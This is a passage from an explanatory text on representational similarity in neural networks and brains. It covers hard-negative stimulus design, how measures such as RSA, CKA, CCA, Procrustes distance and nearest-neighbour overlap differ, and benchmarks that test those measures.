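English and Chinese suit this test because their scripts have almost no characters in common, so character overlap can explain little of the gap. But random non-partners usually differ in topic, so a layer that represented only the topic could also produce a gap. The experiment is strong evidence that the middle layers represent some content in a form shared by both languages, but much weaker evidence of how detailed that content is.

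### Non-partners that look like partners

Wu and colleagues made a finer comparison with arithmetic. They took 1,123 short expressions such as "5+3", wrote each out in English, and compared every numerical expression with every verbal one. They sorted the pairs into three groups.

| Group | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value, different form | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
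| Different value | "5+3" and "nine plus four" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations such as "5+3" and "five plus three" had a high cosine similarity, but this is weak evidence that the model represents their shared value. Models already have similar input vectors for "5" and "five", so averaging the vectors of the separate symbols would also make the two expressions similar. Pairs with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", are more informative because a layer that only translated symbols would be unlikely to give them similar vectors. Wu and colleagues found that these pairs were still more similar than pairs with different values.

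The figure of 13,293 covers all pairs with equal values, including the exact translations, so only 12,170 pairs have the same value in a different form. If the group's average similarity also includes the exact translations, which are about 8% of the pairs, they raise it slightly.

A more serious difficulty is that additions with equal values also have similar first numbers. The second number is always between 1 and 9, so the first numbers must be within 8 of each other. For example, "45+3" and "forty-one plus seven" both equal 48, and both begin with a number in the forties. Most pairs with different values have first numbers that are much further apart, like "45+3" and "six plus two". A layer that encoded only the rough size of the first number would therefore make additions with equal values look similar, even if it didn't compute their sums. A fairer test would check whether "45+3" is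 more similar to "forty-one plus seven" than to "forty-one plus six", which has the same format and first number but equals 47.

Machine-learning researchers call a non-partner like "forty-one plus six" a hard negative because it shares surface features with the true partner but lacks the property of interest. Wu and colleagues built hard negatives for another experiment, which paired English sentences with a logical notation for who did what to whom. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation marks Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. A sentence shares several words with its own notation that a random non-partner would lack, so for 2,233 sentences with two names, the researchers swapped the names in the notation. The notation kept the same words but now described Evelyn selling the cake to Eleanor.

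A layer that represented only which words were present would give the correct and the swapped notation equal similarity scores. The correct notation still scored higher, even when Wu and colleagues also shuffled the order of its parts. BLOOM, however, did hardly better than chance, although its similarity scores had been clearly higher for translations than for random non-partners. The two tasks differ, so BLOOM may just be worse at processing logical notation. But its results are a reason not to treat success with easy non-partners as evidence of a detailed representation of meaning.

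A researcher who uses both random non-partners and hard negatives can divide up the gap in similarity between partners and random non-partners. Suppose partners have a similarity of 0.55, hard negatives 0.48 and random non-partners 0.20. Features that the hard negatives share with the partners can account for 0.28 of the total gap of 0.35. That leaves only 0.07 for the property of interest, and the researcher needs more items, or less variable ones, to measure this remainder reliably.

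### Photographs, drawings and sketches

Matched sets also work in second-order comparisons. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) built a matched set from 42 objects, half natural and half human-made, in *From photos to sketches*. Each object appeared as a photograph, a line drawing with nearly the same contours, and a rougher sketch with distorted contours and less detail. They tested VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs.

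For each kind of picture and each of seven layers, Singer and colleagues computed a matrix of correlation distances between every pair of objects. They then correlated the matrix for photographs with the matrix for drawings, and did the same for the other combinations. To get an unmatched baseline, they shuffled the object labels in one matrix 1,000 times.

The researchers also built matrices from the raw pixels to check whether the pictures were alike to begin with, which shuffling does not show. The pixel matrix for photographs correlated weakly with those for drawings and sketches. The matrices for drawings and sketches correlated more strongly with each other, as expected, since both sets consist of dark lines on a plain background.

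Inside the network, the correlation between photographs and drawings rose until the fourth of five pooling layers (which condense the activations from neighbouring parts of an image), then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same course at a lower level and was close to zero by the last layer analysed. Drawings and sketches remained similar throughout. The network correctly named 79% of the photographs, but only 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. People correctly named 97%, 96% and 90%, respectively.

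Matching by object has not isolated object identity here, because a photograph and a drawing of a chair also have nearly the same outline. Two results suggest that outline contributes to the peak. The correlation was lower for sketches, whose outlines are distorted, and the correlation between photographs and drawings also rose up to the fourth pooling layer in a copy of the network with random weights. That copy had never learned to recognise a chair, so training can account for only part of the rise in the trained network.

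Singer and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations for photographs to tell natural from manufactured objects. It did no better than chance on drawings, even though the matrices for photographs and drawings were very similar in the middle layers. With 42 objects this is not a powerful test, but the result is consistent with the two sets having a similar arrangement in different parts of the activation space.

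### Sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning

One matched set can show that a layer is sensitive to a property, and adding a second set matched on a different property can show whether the layer treats the two separately. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) built one set of sentence pairs with the same grammar but different meanings, and another with the same meaning but different wording. They ran both sets through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

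The stimuli for grammar were about 2,000 sentence pairs in which both sentences had the same sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" both run article, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun. The stimuli for meaning were English paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", and translations into six languages.

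To compare neighbourhoods, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour within one set, then took the two corresponding sentences in the other set and recorded where the second ranked among the first's neighbours. They repeated this in the opposite direction and scaled the result so that 1 means the nearest neighbours are always the same and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. Among 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, and a score of 0.4 to about 600. The score can therefore be high even when the exact nearest neighbours seldom agree.

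Sentence pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, and above 0.4 when they averaged those vectors. Averaging discards word order, which matters for grammar. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and averaging raised their scores. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 throughout.

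The high score for grammar in the earliest layers suggests that part of the score comes directly from the words. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have articles and prepositions in the same places, and often the same ones. Paraphrases also share words, but their low scores in the early layers suggest that shared words are not enough to produce the similarity that appears in later layers.

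Acevedo and colleagues then tried removing each property from the activations. They estimated the part of a sentence's vector that reflects its grammar by averaging the vectors of other sentences with the same word types, so that differences in meaning would largely cancel out. They estimated the part that reflects its meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations. Finally, they subtracted the sentence vector's component along one of these averages.

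| | Identifying the sequence of word types | Finding the paraphrase among the three closest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 85% | 85% |
| Grammar average removed | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning average removed | 85% | 66% |

These figures, each from the best layer, show an almost clean separation. The neighbourhood scores show a less clean one. Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar average noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases. Perhaps no method could remove grammar without losing some of the meaning, because meaning depends partly on grammar, which determines who did what to whom.

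### Sentences with the same words

Most ways of pairing sentences by meaning also pair them by vocabulary. James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) tried to separate the two in *When word order matters*, a study of the human brain. They wrote 108 sentences in six families of 18, each family using mostly the same words. One family started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details such as a time or place, some replaced a word, and some swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

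Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers computed a similarity matrix for each person and correlated it with matrices from several models of sentence meaning, controlling for sentence length. The simplest model averaged the word vectors and ignored word order. Others were transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A third approach turned each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and a fourth made a separate word vector for each role, such as the agent or the recipient.

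Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language regions, and the transformers did no better than the simple word average. But in 84% of these pairs, the two sentences came from different families and had few words in common, so a model could do well by reflecting vocabulary alone. The results were quite different for the 918 pairs within families.

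| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with the brain, pairs within families |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 |

Sentences with swapped roles contain the same words, so the word average scores them as very similar. The brain responses to those sentences were relatively different, which made the word average's correlation negative. Pooling all the pairs had hidden this disagreement. Adding easy non-partners to a second-order comparison can therefore change the sign of a model's correlation as well as its size.

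The case for the role-based models is much less secure than the case against the word average. A correlation of 0.070 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation, although noise in individual scans lowers every score. People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain responses. Fodor and colleagues found this surprising and partly attribute it to differences between the two tasks. In comments published with *When word order matters*, a reviewer pointed out that the role-based models' correlations were strongest in visual cortex, so the way the sentences looked on the screen may have contributed to them.

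The results also do not mean that transformers fail to encode who did what to whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers agreed closely with people's ratings. They conclude only that the transformers' vectors are arranged differently from the brain responses.

### Crossing several features at once

A pair of matched sets differs in one property and is alike in everything else. A factorial design instead combines every level of one feature with every level of the others, so that the features are uncorrelated. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) used a factorial design in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* to test whether networks represent the number of dots in a picture or only quantities that usually correlate with it, such as the area the dots cover.

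Testolin and colleagues combined three numbers of dots (7, 18 and 28) with three levels of size and three of spacing, and drew ten pictures for each of the 27 combinations. Averaging the activation vectors over each set of ten pictures removed the effect of the dots' exact positions. The networks had learned to model pictures of dots without labels or instructions to count. They were tested after one pass through the training pictures ("Young") and after 200 passes ("Mature").

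When the researchers used number, size and spacing together to predict the dissimilarities between the 27 vectors, number had by far the largest effect in both Young and Mature networks. They also took the network design that compared numbers best and correlated its dissimilarities with those of each feature separately. In the Young version, the rank correlation was highest for the convex hull (the area inside a line drawn tightly around all the dots) at 0.69, followed by the total perimeter of the dots at 0.52 and number at 0.51. In the Mature version, it was 0.33 for both number and total perimeter and 0.30 for the convex hull.

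The design separates number from size and spacing, but hardly at all from the dots' total perimeter. Size here means the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all the dots. If each of n dots has area a, then size is S = na², so a = √(S/n). The total perimeter is 2n√(πa), which is proportional to n^(3/4) × S^(1/4), so it depends much more on number than on size. Over the 27 combinations, the logarithms of perimeter and number have a correlation of about 0.95, so the dissimilarity matrices for perimeter and number must be nearly alike.

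Any choice of dots would have had some problem of this kind, because pictures with different numbers of dots can't be matched on every other feature at once. If a researcher doubles the number of dots and keeps each dot the same size, the total area doubles. If the researcher instead halves the area of each dot to keep the total area fixed, the total perimeter rises by about 41%.

Sentences have similar constraints, though no formula describes them. A reviewer of the study of word order recommended pairs that differ in a single element, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". These match in vocabulary and length, but only the first describes something that could ordinarily happen. A layer could separate them by responding to plausibility, without representing who kicked what. "The boy kicked the girl" and "the girl kicked the boy" are about equally plausible, but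 using only reversible events like this one restricts the experiment mostly to people and animals, and the result may not hold for sentences about anything else.

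## What each similarity measure counts as the same

Even with well-matched stimuli, researchers still have to choose how to compare the activations. Every measure responds to some differences between two sets of activation vectors and ignores others. If a change to the activations doesn't affect the score, the measure is said to be invariant to that change. Second-order comparison relies on invariance to rotation, since rotating a network's activation space leaves the Euclidean distances within it unchanged. Some measures also ignore stretching, and some ignore everything except which stimuli are closest together. A perfect score means that two layers are the same except for differences the measure ignores.

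### One pair of networks, five scores

Suppose that two networks, each with a layer of two units, respond to four pictures as follows.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (2, −4) |
| car | (−2, 1) | (−2, 4) |
| bus | (−2, −1) | (−2, −4) |

In both networks, the first unit separates animals from vehicles and the second separates the smaller member of each kind from the larger. The networks differ only in the second unit's activations, which are four times as large in B, so the cat is closest to the dog in A and to the car in B. Five common measures give very different scores for the similarity between A and B.

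| Measure | Score for A and B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of dissimilarity matrices | −0.16 | Are stimuli that are far apart in one layer also far apart in the other? |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | Do the features that vary most in one layer also vary most in the other? |
| Canonical correlation | 1 | Can weighted sums of units recover the same features from both layers? |
| Procrustes distance, squared | 0.4 (0 is a perfect match, 2 the worst) | How closely can a rotation fit one layer onto the other? |
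| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0 | Does each stimulus have the same closest neighbour in both layers? |

None of these scores is wrong. The score of 1 is more useful for finding out whether both networks contain information about size, while the score of 0 is more useful for finding out whether both represent a cat as more similar to a dog than to a car.

### Distances and dot products

In the formulas below, X and Y are the two layers' activation tables, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Each unit's average over the stimuli has been subtracted, which changes nothing in the example because the averages are already zero.

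The first measure is the usual form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), here with Euclidean distances:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation between ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ over all pairs of stimuli i < j

Correlating two layers' distances between stimuli gives the same result if either layer is rotated or reflected, if all its vectors are shifted by the same amount, or if they are all multiplied by the same positive number. A rank correlation also ignores any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. Stretching a layer along one direction can change the result. For example, the cat's distances to the dog, car and bus are 2, 4 and 4.47 in network A, and 8, 4 and 8.94 in network B, which stretches one direction fourfold. The other three pairs repeat these values, and the Pearson correlation between the two networks' distances is slightly negative.

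Negative scores also occur in real data. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) compared brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes with language models given captions of the scenes. Correlations in early visual areas were near zero or negative. They take a negative score to mean that the language models don't emphasise the features that separate the brain responses.

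Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) replaces distances with dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula equals the cosine between the two networks' tables of dot products among stimuli, with each table read as one long list. In network A, the cat's dot products with the cat, dog, car and bus are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In B they are 20, −12, 12 and −20. The dog is similar to the cat in A but dissimilar in B, and the car changes in the opposite direction, which lowers CKA to 512/1088, or 0.47.

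Linear CKA is invariant to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, as Kornblith and colleagues showed. It is not invariant to every invertible linear map (any reversible mixing and rescaling of the units). The simplest counterexample is stretching one unit. Duplicating a unit can have the same effect. If network B had sixteen copies of A's second unit instead of one unit with activations four times as large, all the dot products would be the same and CKA would still be 0.47. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant features among the things that affect CKA.

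*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes RSA as similar to CKA, except that RSA compares distances. The two match exactly if the Euclidean distances are squared and each matrix is then centred so that every row and column averages zero. This leaves −2 times the matrix of dot products, so the cosine between two such matrices is linear CKA. RSA usually subtracts only one overall mean and omits the diagonal, so it can give negative scores, whereas linear CKA always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.47 therefore means something different in each measure. CKA is also biased when there are few stimuli, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses.

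### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has used up the narrower layer. With p units in that layer and correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, a common summary is the mean of their squares:

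CCA(X, Y) = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ²

In the example both correlations are 1, because each feature in A is an exact multiple of one in B. Applying an invertible linear map doesn't change a CCA score, because the weights can undo it. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced a version of CCA for neural networks in 2017, considered this an advantage. The next layer of a network also takes weighted sums, so it could undo the same map and produce the same output.

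Kornblith and colleagues disagreed for two reasons, one of which is a theorem. If a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, and its responses to the stimuli are linearly independent, then weighted sums of its units can produce any list of numbers, one per stimulus. Any measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give every pair of such layers the same score. With 1,000 images and two layers of 4,096 units, CCA similarity would usually be 1 whatever the networks had learned.

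The other reason is that the strength of a feature affects how a network learns, even if a later layer could rescale it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest from the directions in which activations vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar dominant directions, so a measure that discards strength discards something the networks share.

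The two measures differ only in how they weight the features. A layer's activations can be divided into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the patterns that the components of X and Y trace across the stimuli, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their variances, up to a constant. Then

CCA = Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

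CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μⱼ² )

where the sums without subscripts of their own run over all pairs i and j. In the example the patterns are the same in both networks, with values of 16 for kind and 4 for size in A, and 16 and 64 in B. CCA ignores these values, while CKA multiplies by them.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers that had the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time and CCA 10.6%. Two variants of CCA meant to reduce the influence of weak components did little better. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which drops those components first, scored 15.1%, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations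 that account for more of the activity, scored 11.1%. But all the measures did reasonably well when they repeated the test on transformers, so CCA does not fail this test on every kind of network.

### Rotations and neighbours

Procrustes distance asks how close two layers become once a researcher has rotated or reflected one to fit the other as well as possible:

d(X, Y)² = min ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

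The minimum is over all rotations and reflections R, and ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If the layers differ in width, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's table. They usually scale both tables to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 first, which makes the distance ignore uniform scaling and puts its square between 0 and 2. Procrustes distance then has the same invariances as linear CKA, but it gives weak components more influence than CKA does.

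Mutual nearest neighbours discards most of the geometry. For each stimulus, a researcher finds its k closest neighbours in each layer and records what fraction of them the two lists share:

m(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N(xᵢ) ∩ N(yᵢ)| / k

Here N(xᵢ) is the set of stimulus i's k nearest neighbours in the first layer, and N(yᵢ) is the set in the second. Changes that preserve these sets don't affect the score, even if they alter the distances within them, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. Moving two distant clusters further apart also has no effect.

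The score depends on k and on the number of stimuli, n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it must approach 1 as k approaches the size of the whole collection, because every stimulus is then a neighbour of every other. Two unrelated layers would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 stimuli and about 0.1 among 100. A score of 0.12 is therefore far above chance with 1,000 stimuli but only slightly above it with 100.

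In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used mutual nearest neighbours to argue that networks come to represent the world alike as they improve, a claim that other researchers dispute. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They reasoned that CKA is too strict because it also counts the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is sensible, but they made it after seeing CKA's result. When they gradually restricted a version of CKA to closer neighbours, the trend became clearer. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion, much more about which items are close together than about how whole collections are arranged.

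### Testing the measures themselves

Because similarity measures disagree, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran one of the first systematic tests of them in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. Most of their tests compared copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, trained from different random starting weights.

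PWCCA was too sensitive to a network's starting weights. It gave a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. CKA and Procrustes distance were better for identifying corresponding layers.

CKA did badly on the opposite test. For each measure, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured change was larger than the measured difference between two copies with different starting weights. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. With nothing deleted, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

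| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registered the change | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's insensitivity to its use of squared strengths, which lets the largest components dominate. Suppose a layer has one component of strength 10 and fifty of strength 1, where strength is the square root of the λ in the formula above. Deleting all fifty weak components lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.998, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.37. If the layer used its strongest component for sentence length and the other fifty for meaning, CKA would barely change even though the deletion removed everything a researcher studying meaning cared about.

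In a larger set of tests, Ding and colleagues measured how well each score tracked differences in accuracy. For layers at different depths, judged by the film-review classifier, the rank correlation was 0.905 for CKA, 0.890 for Procrustes distance and 0.829 for PWCCA. When they deleted components, it was 0.870 for PWCCA, 0.860 for Procrustes distance and 0.751 for CKA. The correlation for Procrustes distance was within 0.015 of the highest in both cases. It also had the highest average over all the language tests, but by a small margin (0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA). On two sets of difficult sentences, involving antonyms and numbers, no measure's correlation reached 0.25.

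In one of the later tests, a hundred copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed of their final training had accuracies between 0 and nearly 60% on an unfamiliar kind of sentence. PWCCA tracked these differences best. In the first test, its sensitivity to random seeds had looked like a fault because the seeds were supposed to be irrelevant, but some of that sensitivity evidently reflected real differences in behaviour.

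Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that should not matter but lower CKA anyway. They made two separate clouds of 10,000 points and moved one cloud away from the other. The points within each cloud kept their relative positions, yet CKA between the original and altered versions quickly fell below 0.2. They then shifted an image classifier's activations for all the pictures of one class, in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

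Even one stimulus can have this effect. As a single activation vector x moves away without limit, CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

( 1/(n − 1) ) × ( ‖x‖² / average squared length ) × √D

where D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. With 10,000 images, a vector of average length and D = 25, the limit is 0.0005, even though 9,999 of the images have not moved. In Davari and colleagues' experiment the vector had to travel a long way before CKA became low, so this is a danger mainly for layers with extreme outliers. Measures that use only the order of the distances resist the problem. According to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), the damage that outliers can do to such a measure depends on what proportion of the points they make up and not on how far away they are.

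Davari and colleagues also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. They arranged those scores into a picture of a Christmas tree, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. CKA scores can therefore change substantially while behaviour barely changes. However, ordinary training doesn't aim at a particular CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA. CKA weights features by their variance, so it can both miss the loss of many weak features and exaggerate a change in a single strong one.

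### The ReSi benchmark

Comparing similarity measures fairly requires pairs of networks whose true similarity is already known. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that provides such pairs. It covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests establish the true similarity in two ways.

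For two of the tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed and checked whether pairs with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy or in their individual predictions.

The other four tests rely on how the researchers made the networks. In three of them, the researchers trained groups of networks differently, and a good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The groups differ in how many of their training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue predicted the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training examples. The sixth test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers of one network as more similar than distant layers.

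No measure was consistently the best. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which is little used and related to mutual nearest neighbours. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. RSA and SVCCA are popular but did not stand out in general.

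For BERT on film reviews, the similarity measure that does best depends on the test. The first and last columns are correlations, and the three between them show how well the score separates the groups (1 is perfect).

| Measure | Different predictions | Random labels | Artificial clues | Altered examples | Order of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
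| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, yet pairs of networks with higher PWCCA similarity tend to differ more in their predictions. Validating PWCCA only on layer order, as Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test comes close to doing, would not reveal this problem.

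Small choices within a measure also matter. The Procrustes distance in the table scales every layer to the same overall size before fitting it. Without that step, its score for telling apart the groups with random labels rises from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on random labels had presumably changed the size of BERT's activations, and scaling removes that difference.

A low score in ReSi doesn't always mean the measure is bad, because the benchmark's correct answers are partly assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside. When every measure does poorly, as with the artificial clues in BERT, the groups may not differ much in the layer the researchers examined. ReSi is better evidence that the measures' rankings change from test to test than that any particular measure is bad.

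### When the measures agree

Different measures sometimes give similar results. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using many measures, and most of the measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order. The models included an untrained network, networks trained on artificial images and large models trained on photographs, so some pairs probably differed enough for almost any measure to detect it. But measures often disagree in ReSi's two prediction tests, which compare networks that differ only in their random seed.

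Similarity measures that agree when comparing models of one kind may disagree in other comparisons. When Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, the results depended on the measure and on how the vision models had been trained.

### What a linear readout could recover

The choice between CKA and CCA can seem to be a matter of taste about geometry. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give it a practical meaning. They imagine someone who wants to read a property of the stimuli from a layer using a weighted sum of its units. Let z be the target, a list with one number per stimulus, such as 1 for small things and −1 for large ones. The best weights w are those that maximise

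(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is larger when the output Xw agrees with the target. The second is a penalty, and G determines what it penalises. Harvey and colleagues find the best weights for each layer separately, then multiply the two outputs for each stimulus and add up the products. This sum is large if both layers give strong and similar outputs. They average it over random targets and scale the result so that a layer's similarity with itself is 1.

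Penalizing large weights gives exactly linear CKA. Penalizing large outputs, regardless of the size of the weights, gives the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width. The weight penalty discourages reading a faint feature, because amplifying it takes large weights, while the output penalty does not penalize the amplification itself.

The four pictures make this concrete. With a penalty on weights (and its constant set to 1), the best output for kind has strength 4 in both networks, while the best output for size has strength 1 in network A and 16 in B. The similarity is

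(4 × 4 + 1 × 16) / ( √(4² + 1²) × √(4² + 16²) ) = 32/68 = 0.47

which is the CKA score from before. With a penalty on outputs, kind and size both come out at strength 1 in both networks, and the similarity is 1. Which penalty is more realistic depends on what reads the layer. Amplifying a faint feature also amplifies any noise in the units, so CKA's penalty seems the better model of a brain. CCA's seems closer to a computer program that can apply any weights to exact activations.

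Harvey and colleagues also show that if two layers are close in Procrustes distance, after the scaling that matches the chosen penalty, their best readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if the differences between the layers are concentrated in a few dimensions. Procrustes distance is the stricter test because many small differences spread over many dimensions can add up to a large distance and still have little effect on the average readout.

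Because CKA averages over random targets, two layers can get a high score by agreeing on most targets while disagreeing about the one property in question. The average gives equal weight to every way of assigning numbers to the stimuli, including assignments that correspond to no property of interest. In the layer with fifty weak components, CKA stayed at 0.998 although fifty features had become impossible to read. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could use a fixed target instead of the average. Their framework covers only linear readouts, so it does not apply to information that a later layer could extract only with a nonlinear function.

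### Choosing a measure from the claim

A researcher can often find the right measure by asking which differences would make the claim false. For example, the claim that one layer represents English sentences and their French translations in the same place would be false if the whole French set were shifted or rotated away from the English set. All five measures ignore such shifts and rotations, so none of them can test whether each sentence lies close to its translation. A researcher can test this directly by checking whether each English sentence is closer to its translation than to other French sentences, or can train a classifier on one set and test it on the other, as Singer and colleagues did with photographs and drawings.

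CCA is suitable for testing whether two networks contain the same linearly readable information, because it ignores differences in feature strength, but it needs many more stimuli than units. CKA or RSA is better for testing whether they emphasise the same features, since both measures take strength into account. Procrustes distance is useful for detecting whether a layer has changed at all, for instance after further training, because CKA can miss the loss of weak features. Mutual nearest neighbours is the most direct test of which items have the most similar representations in a network, as in a search engine that retrieves similar pictures.

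Local measures, which respond mainly to close neighbours, need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models using two versions of CKA. The linear version was stable with 10,000 images, while the local version still varied slightly more with 30,000. Local results also depend more on which stimuli are used, so they deserve less confidence when the stimulus set is small.

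An overall similarity score may be the wrong tool for a claim about a single property, such as size or meaning. Two layers can have a CKA of 0.9 because they represent everything except that property similarly. A more direct test is to decode the property from each layer and compare the results, or to use stimuli that vary in little besides that property.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest default measures for each type of data: CKA or distance correlation (another measure that compares matrices of distances) for language, Jaccard similarity for images, and measures of neighbours for graphs. These are reasonable starting points when the claim doesn't determine which measure to use, but results vary enough within each type of data that it is usually better to choose a measure that fits the claim.

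Researchers should choose the measure before they see the scores. There are 24 measures available and several ways to prepare the activations for each, so someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that supports their hypothesis. Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures and relating each to the kind of similarity it captures. Disagreements between measures can then be informative. High canonical correlation with low CKA suggests that two layers contain the same features at different strengths, as in networks A and B. High CKA with little overlap in each stimulus's nearest neighbours suggests that the two layers group stimuli into similar broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, but differ in which animals they represent as most alike.

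## Similarity inherited from the input

No measure can correct for similarity that was already in the stimuli. Two photographs of a white boat on blue water have nearly the same pixels, and almost any network will give them similar activation vectors, even before training. Two networks that receive the same photographs will therefore have similarity matrices that agree to some extent, whatever the networks have learned. The same is true of sentences that share words. To draw conclusions about learning, researchers need to work out how much of a score comes from the similarity of the stimuli.

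### Why similar inputs stay similar

A single layer with random weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose each unit forms a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Take two inputs of equal length, separated by an angle α (in radians). If the layer has a great many units, the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors settles at

( (π − α) cos α + sin α ) / π

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) derives this formula for units spaced evenly around a circle, and it also holds for random weights in higher dimensions.

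| Angle between inputs | Cosine of inputs | Cosine of activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

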